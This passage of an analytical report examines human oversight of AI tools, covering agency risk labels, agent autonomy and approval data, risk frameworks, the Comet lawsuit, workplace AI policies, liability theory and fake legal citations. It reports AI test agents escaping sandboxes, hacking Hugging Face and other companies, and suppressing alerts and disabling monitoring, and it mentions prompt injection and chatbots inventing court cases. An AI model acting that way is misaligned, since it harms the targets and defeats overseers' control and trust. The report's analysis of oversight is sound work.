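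But 175 uses, about 85% of those that had a higher-risk label, kept it, and eight gained one. The definition had also changed, so some of the 32 that lost the label may have fallen outside the new definition. Widespread evasion would probably have produced more downgrades among uses that agencies had already declared risky. The matched sample is weak evidence about new uses, though, because an agency that labels a tool low-impact from the start never has to downgrade it.

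OPM thinks agencies make the opposite mistake. Its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* describes other agencies as "overly cautious" about AI in hiring. This is plausible, since an official who wrongly chooses the lower label may get the blame if something goes wrong. It also suggests that the high-impact label is burdensome enough to deter some agencies from using AI at all, which gives agencies that want to use a tool a reason to avoid the label.

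Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, broadly welcomed OPM's guidance but objected to how it treats tools that assess applicants. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries argues that a summary or recommendation can strongly influence a hiring decision without being covered by the safeguards. The experiments in which people followed biased hiring recommendations support this concern.

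Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to determine whether AI plays any part in a decision. That test would close the loophole, but it would also cover many minor tools, as California's early drafts on automated decisions would have.

A smaller fix would be to enforce the existing duty to publish reasons when an agency decides that a listed use isn't high-impact. Homeland Security said it lowered the label on a visa database because officers use the AI as an advanced search function. It gave no reason for lowering the label on a mobile identity tool for travellers, although that change needed more explanation, and it deleted the safeguard information it had already published about the tool.

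Staff shortages may also undermine the review that justifies a lower label. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work without a person only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a strong risk management framework. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, still favoured keeping humans in the loop.

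If an agency loses the staff who checked an AI tool's output, more of its decisions will rest on the AI, and the tool may become high-impact under M-25-21. But someone at the agency has to notice the change and reclassify the tool, and the agency may then have fewer staff to carry out the safeguards required for high-impact AI.

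## AI agents that act on computers

Companies already sell AI agents that browse websites, edit files and send messages without a person approving each step. Despite this autonomy, agents are not among the most tightly regulated AI products. Few laws impose the conditions that Rudolf Rojas set for letting them work without a person, and their makers and users mostly decide how to oversee them.

### What developers disclose

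In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources such as manuals, demos and company policies. They then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

The researchers rated autonomy on a scale from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only watches. Eight of the 45 fields covered safety, for a total of 240 safety fields across all the agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%).

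| Type of agent | Number | Typical autonomy level | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1–3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents, once deployed | 13 | 3–5 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The chat group, which is the least autonomous, disclosed the most, the opposite of what we would expect if autonomy brought closer scrutiny. The developer may matter more than the level of autonomy, since large AI companies published the most about safety and make several of the chat assistants. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus, another agent in the chat group, had information in one.

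Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, has the highest autonomy in the Index, at levels 4 to 5. It carries out a user's request without asking for approval, and the user can't easily step in until it finishes. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no outside testing. The only containment they found documented was against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file. By contrast, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks before sensitive steps such as checkout, and OpenAI has published a safety report on it.

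Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that run by themselves had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once.

An empty field means the researchers found no public information, so a developer may have tested its agent and kept the results private. The researchers didn't test any agents themselves, and some of these products have changed since. The Index also left out anything below level 2, so it can't show whether agents face stricter oversight than simpler tools.

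Most of the agents meet some outside standard (only five had none documented). The usual ones, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, cover how a company protects its systems and data. On Fabric's scale, an agent with one of these certificates would count as following an industry standard, even though certification doesn't involve testing whether the agent does its tasks correctly, such as booking the right flight.

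### How people supervise agents

The best public data on how people use this freedom come from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code and 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

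Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of vigilance. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came from users who already had enough help. The study doesn't report how many mistakes users failed to notice. The experienced group also leaves out people who disliked the product, since they had presumably stopped using it well before their 750th session.

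A person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions the customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions, and a staff check found that it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when there was none. The gap is still worrying because people seem to be least involved in the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

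In the sample, 0.8% of the actions (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic could not tell whether any of these were tests rather than real work.

Claude also scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. Few groups scored high on both. This fits what IMA India heard from companies, which keep people involved where mistakes would be serious, but it may also reflect the kind of work agents were doing. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result and undo most mistakes.

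### Why approval gives way to monitoring

If an agent needs 200 actions to fix a bug, a person who spends 10 seconds checking each one will take about 33 minutes, and the agent has to wait every time. At one second per action, the checks take just over three minutes, but the person is hardly checking anything. Someone who monitors the agent instead can do other work and look in when something seems wrong.

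People also stop paying attention to an agent's requests for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. They probably think more carefully about a single plan than about each command in a long series.

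Anthropic tested how often people stop dangerous requests from AI agents, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one, set up so that approving it could do no harm. The testers stopped 13.6% of these requests, while an automated check stopped 89%. Testers who had answered 50 or more requests stopped only about 5%.

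The automated check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six that it missed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Approval of this kind is close to nominal human review, even though each tester could refuse any command.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also found a difference in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose which method to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

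The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests wear people down, but points out that the automated check still misses 11% of dangerous actions. The number of dangerous actions that get through also depends on how much the agents do. Testers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the automated check did, so the check would lose its advantage if agents running under it attempted about eight times as many.

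In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for Claude Code on its individual and small-team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Many users had loosened the old approval rule before Anthropic did. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. In Fabric's terms, this is ad-hoc practice, because each user's preference determined how closely the agent was checked. An employer can turn it into organization policy by fixing the setting for all staff.

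### Approval that depends on risk

Many products now ask for approval only before risky steps. Four of the agents in the Index, for example, stop only for steps such as logging in or paying. According to Huxiu's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese adaptation of a Brookings article, such limits are hard to set because very detailed permissions cancel out the time an agent saves, while broad ones let it reach its goal in ways nobody expected.

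*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) helps organizations decide how strictly to oversee an AI agent. An organization scores its agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and the sensitivity of its data. The agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or has level 5 autonomy, medium-risk if its highest score is 2, and low-risk if it scores 1 on every dimension.

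Take the hypothetical agent that pays a company's invoices. In one version, it drafts payments in the accounting system and a clerk approves each one. In the other, it pays through the bank by itself, while the clerk watches and can intervene. The scores below are one reasonable reading of the criteria:

| Dimension | Clerk approves each payment | Agent pays by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 |
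| Action authority | 2 | 3 |
| System reach | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 |
| Other eight dimensions together | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 17 | 21 |
| Average | 1.42 | 1.75 |
| Tier | Medium | High |

Medium-risk agents need safeguards such as an emergency off-switch and closer monitoring. High-risk agents need continuous monitoring and third-party validation, and may need the board's approval. Removing the clerk's approval therefore brings stricter oversight here, as the autonomy explanation predicts, but the agent is in the top tier because of its new powers to move money and reach the bank. A 20-dollar limit on each payment would greatly reduce the possible loss but wouldn't lower the tier.

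The average has no effect on the result, because it can reach 1.5 only if at least one score is 2 or more, which already rules out the low tier. In effect, the scheme is a list of 12 warning signs, any one of which is enough for the strictest treatment. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that many low risks shouldn't cancel out one high risk. But four of their seven sample agents are high-risk and none is low-risk, so the scheme might give a company with 50 agents little help in deciding which to check first.

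One of the four is a decision-support tool whose user makes every final decision. It is rated high-risk because it may handle regulated data, so an agent can reach the top tier with very little autonomy. The sample transaction agent is rated only medium-risk because the researchers gave it a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that can only read or advise. Yet they define transaction agents as able to execute financial transactions, which seems to call for a 3. A manager who wants a quick launch could score an agent just as leniently.

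#### Agents that write code for banks

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes rules for coding agents in regulated industries. They classify each task by its regulatory impact, its closeness to customers, how easily the bank can reverse it and whether it involves personal data. The same agent therefore gets more or less freedom depending on what it is working on:

- To change the threshold for approving loans, the agent must stop before it writes any code. A person approves its approach and later authorizes the release.
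- To update the transfer screen in a banking app, the agent writes and tests the code by itself, but a person approves the release.
- To add a field to an internal log, the agent writes, tests and releases the code. Monitoring software alerts a person if something goes wrong.

Under Kang's rules, the risk assessment determines how much autonomy an agent gets, whereas in ARC autonomy is one of the assessment's inputs. A bank that followed Kang's rules would apply its lightest checks to its most autonomous agents, because it would give them only low-risk work. This arrangement is sensible, and it is the opposite of Fabric's pattern.

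The rules for loosening oversight are weaker. A type of task can move to a lighter tier after at least 20 clean releases in a row, if reviewers reject less than 5% of the agent's work and the compliance team agrees. But even if one release in 20 caused a problem, the chance of 20 clean releases in a row would be 36% (0.95 to the power of 20). A low rejection rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped reading. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests, which would meet the 5% threshold. Kang does suggest tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something, which would help show whether they are still reading.

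Kang estimates that a bank using these tiers would keep 84–97% of the speed it gains from coding agents. That figure comes from a model rather than a trial at a bank.

#### Singapore's principles

In May 2026 Singapore brought together AI developers, government safety institutes and academics to discuss AI safety. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the results in July as the *Singapore Consensus*, with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The companion report has ten principles, including that an organization should give an agent no more access than it needs, be able to trace the agent's actions to an identity, and be able to interrupt it.

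The principles aren't binding. Bengio and colleagues write that governance mechanisms for agents "are only just beginning to emerge", and that some principles are much easier to apply than others. An organization can restrict one agent's access with existing tools, but researchers are still working out how to keep groups of agents stable. The model's developer, the company that deploys the agent and the cloud provider also share responsibility, so each may assume another has done the checks.

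### Laws that already apply

An agent's owner still has to obey the laws that cover the task. Data protection law applies if the agent handles personal data. In the EU, a company that uses an agent to rank job applicants will have to follow the rules for high-risk AI. In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed the contract, so an agent can commit its owner to a purchase the owner never saw.

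Some financial rules limit autonomy directly. The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy, which Kang describes, requires a person to take part in or oversee any use of AI to approve credit, open accounts, or approve deposits, withdrawals and transfers. By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that the main US guidance on managing risk from banks' models explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, though they still cite it as a reason to rate customer-facing transaction agents as at least medium-risk. US banks' other duties still apply, including the duty to tell borrowers why they were refused credit.

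Laws on computer access may restrain agents less than website owners had hoped. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products weren't authorized to use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to label Comet's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Comet's agent from the site.

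On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that, in the court's view, when a customer sends Comet to shop on Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity. Civil liberties groups including the Knight First Amendment Institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law. The decision concerns a preliminary order and two anti-hacking laws, so Amazon may still have other claims.

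Ropes & Gray say Comet's assistant cannot operate independently because it relies on the user's directions and on instructions from Perplexity's servers, but the AI Agent Index rates Comet's autonomy the highest of any agent it covers. Both can be right, because Comet waits for a user's request and then needs no further help. The court's approach differs sharply from Britain's law on self-driving cars, which moves responsibility from the person to a company once the person no longer has to watch. Under the two anti-hacking laws, Comet's user still seems to be the one who acts, however little they can do after sending the request.

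### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

California's law on the most powerful AI models, in effect since January 2026, didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, large developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Developers send the required reports to a state office, not to the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that it is still strong but the work isn't finished.

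The companies made the earliest changes themselves. OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI also promised more isolated test environments and more monitoring. The International Bar Association reported in September that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed that their own agents had hacked companies during tests. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. In Fabric's terms, these are organization policies, which each company can change.

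State officials relied on existing laws. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and attorneys general from other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. The coalition included 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama opened an investigation later in August, and California followed in September.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking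 risks* (2026) reports that the state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable".

OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit appears to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the incident. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

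The fines may matter less than the other remedies California is seeking. The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both entities, the fines would total no more than $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and is seeking court orders requiring the company to change its practices. Those orders could make some of OpenAI's voluntary safeguards legally binding.

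California could act much faster on driverless cars. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after a car dragged a pedestrian, without going to court. The lawsuit came nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI had no permit for the state to suspend. The federal government hasn't filled this gap. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that President Trump's accord with AI companies lets them define the scope of their own oversight.

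### Should the law require approval?

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions has clear advantages. An inspector can check a log for the approval, the company knows who was responsible, and a mistaken payment can't leave the account while it awaits approval. The rule also doesn't depend on how far a company trusts its own product.

Anthropic argues that it is too early to require particular forms of oversight. It says that requiring approval for every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Its experiment with paid testers supports the first claim. If people stop only about one dangerous command in seven, a law requiring them to approve every action would mostly lead them to tire and approve by habit.

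But Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more code changes. Its evidence also comes mainly from programming, and it acknowledges that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

Monitoring can't reverse a payment or recall an email, and it fails if the agent can interfere with it. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A regulator would also find it harder to check that someone could have intervened than to check a log of approvals.

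A better rule might require approval only for actions that are irreversible or could cause large losses. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 500 actions would ask about four times instead of 500. Reviewers might give rarer requests more attention, as they seem to do with whole plans. But testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer requests won't be enough. Each request would also have to make the consequences clear, and the reviewer would need the time and knowledge to judge them. An automated check and a spending limit would still be useful for the mistakes that people miss.

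Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally suggests that it would accept much of this in practice. The remaining disagreement is mostly over who decides which actions need approval. The Bank of Thailand has decided this for its banks, while most users of agents can change the approval setting themselves.

Anthropic's standard is flexible, but it would still constrain developers if lawmakers made it binding. Comet's users can't easily intervene once it starts a task, and the makers of four other agents in the Index would have to show that users can stop those agents.

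## Everyday assistants at work

Many people who use AI agents can choose how closely to check them, and office workers have at least as much freedom with chatbots and writing aids. In August 2026 the pollster Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) lists writing and editing (51% of users) and search or research (49%) as the most common uses.

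Laws on data protection, copyright and discrimination still apply when employees use AI assistants, but they rarely specify how to check an AI draft. Even the EU AI Act leaves most such tools to voluntary codes.

### Oversight without a specific rule

Suppose a customer service worker at a furniture company asks a chatbot to draft a reply to a complaint about a late delivery. Four things might stop a bad reply.

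- The vendor's default filters block some kinds of content, such as abuse. The employer can sometimes adjust them, as the organization behind Fabric's writing assistant did when it chose the least restrictive setting. A filter of this kind wouldn't notice that the draft promises a refund the company doesn't offer.
- The team's shared settings can include standing instructions, such as "never promise a refund". These save each worker from having to remember the rule, but an outdated instruction puts the same mistake in everyone's drafts.
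- The employer's acceptable-use policy lists which tools staff may use, what data they may enter and which documents need a second reader. It might forbid pasting the customer's address into a public chatbot.
- The worker reads the draft before sending it.

A wrong delivery date will probably go unnoticed unless the worker catches it while reading. On Fabric's scale, this check is ad-hoc practice because each worker decides how carefully to read.

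### Many employees don't know the rules

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, while 42% used tools from their employer. Asked about generative AI, 41% of employees said their organization had a policy or guidance, 6% said it had a ban, 34% said it had neither, and 19% didn't know. More than half (56%) had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

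In the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, employees were most likely to have put company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools if their employer banned generative AI (67%), less likely if a policy guided its use (56%), and least likely if there was no policy (33%). These survey figures don't neatly fit the paper's suggestion that careless use may be due to weak governance.

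These figures don't show that policies cause leaks. Some companies probably wrote their policy or ban after a leak, and companies where staff use AI heavily have more reason to write one. A policy may also teach employees what counts as sensitive, so that they report uploads that others wouldn't mention. Still, the figures suggest that a written policy is not enough to prevent leaks.

The US figures are similar. In Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* (2025), 44% of employees said their organization had begun to integrate AI, but only 30% said it had guidelines or a formal policy. In August 2026, 26% told Gallup that their organization had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI. Such a plan isn't quite the same as rules for using AI.

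Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, looked inside one software company. Between July and September 2026, one employee interviewed 98 colleagues across 11 teams by video call, for 10 to 30 minutes each. The interviewer asked 65 of them about the company's policy on AI tools and data:

| Answer | Use AI less often (0–3 out of 5) | Use AI often (4–5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not aware of a policy, or unclear on its details | 28 | 31 | 59 |
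| Aware of a policy and follows it | 1 | 5 | 6 |

So 91% didn't know of a policy or weren't clear on what it required, including 31 of the 36 people who used AI most. Frequent users were slightly more likely to know the rules, but the bottom row has only six people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The interviewer also asked ten people whether their AI tools could carry out actions. One said theirs could do so without supervision, three said only with approval, two said no, and four weren't sure. The sample is tiny, but employees can hardly supervise a tool if they don't know whether it can act alone.

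Some employees described shared settings, and one described using a second model to check the first one's output, but Verì had no evidence on whether either practice reduced mistakes. The study also can't show whether the company had no policy or had one that employees didn't know about. The interviewees were volunteers talking to a colleague in a study their employer had commissioned, and they were not offered the answer "I know the policy and ignore it".

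Vendors' surveys of unapproved tools give similar or higher numbers, though these companies often sell products meant to address the problem. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) quotes an executive at Okta, a security company, who said that 52% of workers use AI tools their employer hasn't approved. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) puts the figure at half of workers each month. In a survey of 1,020 employees by Resume Now, a careers website, 76% used AI tools they had found themselves. This wasn't necessarily against the rules, since about half of them said their employer supplied no tools or only free public ones.

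### When people stop checking

If nobody else reviews a draft, its quality depends on when the user decides to look closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about when they check its output. The users checked less when a task mattered little, when they were short of time or when the AI had already done well. One became careful again only after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

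The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an AI coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious fault that made a built-in test fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent fault that the test did not catch. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

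In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the built-in test, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In one billing task, the faulty code ignored refunds, and running the supplied example again would not reveal this. A participant had to think of entering, say, a 40-dollar charge and a 40-dollar refund, and notice that the balance wasn't zero. When participants did produce evidence like this, they misread it in five of 35 cases.

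A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, people may often miss silent faults in assistants that are usually right.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is awkward for employers, because inexperienced staff may benefit most from an assistant but be least able to check its work.

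The tasks were artificial, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the stakes felt low. People might check more carefully in their own jobs, or less carefully without researchers recording them. Matching effort to the stakes is sensible, but participants often wrongly thought they had checked enough.

### When informal checking is enough

In much office work, a missed mistake does little harm and is easy to spot and reverse later. If an AI summary of a meeting gives the wrong room for the next one, somebody notices, sends a correction and loses a few minutes.

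Formal review could easily take more time than it saves. Suppose a company's 200 employees each write 10 AI-assisted messages a week, and a second person spends three minutes reviewing each one. The reviews would take 100 hours a week. If 2% of the 2,000 messages contain a mistake that takes 10 minutes to fix, fixing all 40 would take less than seven hours, so the company would spend about 15 times as much time on review as it could save. Review would break even only if the average mistake took up two and a half hours of work, or more if reviewers missed some.

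A few messages may carry most of the risk. For example, a single wrong price in a contract could cost the company more than a year of messages that give the wrong meeting room. In that case, the company would do better to review only contracts, provided that staff can tell them apart from other messages.

### Shavell's four factors

A similar comparison applies to governments, which can check an activity beforehand or let victims sue afterwards. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper in the economics of law, identifies four factors that bear on the choice:

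- Knowledge: whether the authorities or the people involved know more about the risk.
- Ability to pay: whether whoever causes the harm could afford to compensate for all of it.
- The chance of escaping a lawsuit: whether victims would know whom to sue, and bother to.
- Administrative costs: what it costs to run each system.

The second and third factors matter because lawsuits prevent harm only if the threat of being sued changes behaviour beforehand. In the simplest model in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a company's socially optimal spending on care, x, minimizes x + p(x)h, where h is the harm from an accident and p(x) is its probability, which falls as the company spends more.

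For example, a company could spend $2,000 on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $1 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard is worth buying because it reduces the expected harm by $5,000. But a company with only $300,000 can't lose more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected payout by just $1,500, and the company has no financial reason to buy it. The same is true of a rich company if victims successfully sue only 30% of the time.

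Here is one way to apply the four factors to a writing assistant and a driverless car:

| Factor | Writing assistant | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The user knows what the text is for. Favours liability | The company knows its software best. Favours liability |
| Ability to pay | Most mistakes are small. Favours liability | A small company may be unable to pay for a serious crash. Favours regulation |
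| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | A victim may not know that AI was involved, or may have lost too little to sue. Favours regulation | Crashes are visible and the car records data. Favours liability |
| Administrative costs | Officials would have to check an enormous number of harmless texts. Favours liability | One approval can cover a whole fleet. Makes regulation affordable |

Leaving writing assistants without oversight seems reasonable, except that they cause some harms that nobody traces back to them. The case for approving driverless cars in advance is not entirely one-sided, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes autonomous vehicles among the technologies for which liability has a "vital role".

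The size of the possible harm is probably the deciding factor for cars. Shavell's 1983 paper concludes that the law should directly constrain serious health hazards. A fleet-wide fault could also cost more than the carmaker owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that even large firms can cause more harm than they could pay for, and that such firms have little reason to buy insurance unless the law requires it.

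Governments can also combine regulation with liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that this generally works better than either one alone, because regulators don't know enough about the risks and injurers don't always pay for the harm they cause. California requires permits for driverless cars and still allows lawsuits over them.

Autonomy isn't one of the four factors, but it can affect them. For example, a person who approves a text before sending it usually knows what it is for, and anyone the text harms has someone to sue.

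### From drafts to court filings

Whether informal checking is justified depends on what the text is for. But an employee can use the same general assistant to draft a birthday message or a legal brief, so they can move from trivial to serious work without installing anything or asking permission.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York over a passenger's injured knee. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research, and it produced at least six court decisions that didn't exist. The lawyer asked the chatbot whether the cases were real and accepted its answer that they were. A colleague signed the brief that cited them without looking them up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

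None of the usual reasons for informal oversight applied to court filings. An invented case has a plausible name and number, so it looks much like a real one. Once it is in a filing, the other side and the judge waste time looking for it, and the client's case may suffer. The lawyer's signature was supposed to be the safeguard, but the human review behind it was nominal.

Fines did not stop lawyers from filing false AI citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction for such citations, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over invented authorities, and fined two of them. The third took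 responsibility for the filing but avoided a fine after explaining that it had arrived at the last minute.

A firm's own policy may not help either. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a post on a blog about chatbot failures, Brinsa describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own policy and over 200 trained staff. His filing attributed quotations to real cases that didn't contain them. When someone pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm.

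Lawyers already had a duty to check their filings, and federal courts could punish a lawyer who filed invented cases, whatever tool had produced them. Some judges nevertheless began to require lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed requiring such a certificate in 2023 but dropped the proposal the next year, after many lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough.

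Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the Tenth Circuit, by contrast, now requires a person to review every filing that uses AI, and calls this requirement unprecedented. In Shavell's terms, the court has added a duty that applies before harm occurs to the penalties that apply afterward.

The objection that this duplicates an existing duty has some merit. The judge can't see whether a lawyer reviewed a filing, only whether its citations are false, and lawyers could already get into trouble for false citations. But a citation is much easier to check than a silent fault in software, because the lawyer knows what to look for. At three minutes each, opening 30 cited cases takes an hour and a half. A rule that names this step gives a rushed lawyer less reason to assume a colleague has done it. Reading each case closely enough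 to confirm it supports the argument takes longer, and the lawyer in Brinsa's example failed at that part.

Employers have also restricted AI tools after accidents. In 2023 Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices after engineers put internal source code into ChatGPT. The engineers were doing ordinary work, fixing code and summarizing a meeting. The harm came from what they typed in, so checking the answers more carefully wouldn't have prevented it.

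### Informality by choice and by accident

One company may weigh the risk and decide that staff can use a particular assistant for internal drafts without a second reader. Another may have no rule because its managers don't know that anyone uses AI. The two look alike from outside because employees at both check their own work.

If the first company's sales team starts using its assistant for contracts, a manager who knows about the tool can ask whether the old arrangement still makes sense, but nobody at the second company can do this. Similarly, a clinic that chose an AI note-taker can tell its doctors what to look for in the drafts, but it can't do so for a free app that one doctor installed privately.

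Fabric can't measure unnoticed use, because practitioners could only describe systems they knew about. The Melbourne survey suggests that such use is common. Of employees who use AI, 57% said they had hidden their use of it or presented its output as their own. Some of their managers may know and not mind, so this isn't a direct count of unnoticed use.

In Human Resources Director, the Okta executive argues that bans push AI use out of sight instead of stopping it. Okta has an interest in this claim because it sells an alternative to bans, but the high rate of uploads at companies with bans supports it. A ban can still make sense for a few kinds of data, such as patient records or unreleased source code, especially if the employer provides an approved tool for everything else.

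An employer that wants to choose its informal practices for AI use first has to find out what they are. An anonymous staff survey, with no penalty for past use, is inexpensive and would probably show that some staff use AI for contracts and personnel files as well as meeting notes. The employer could then require a second person to review the contracts and personnel files, and let the people who write the meeting notes check their own.
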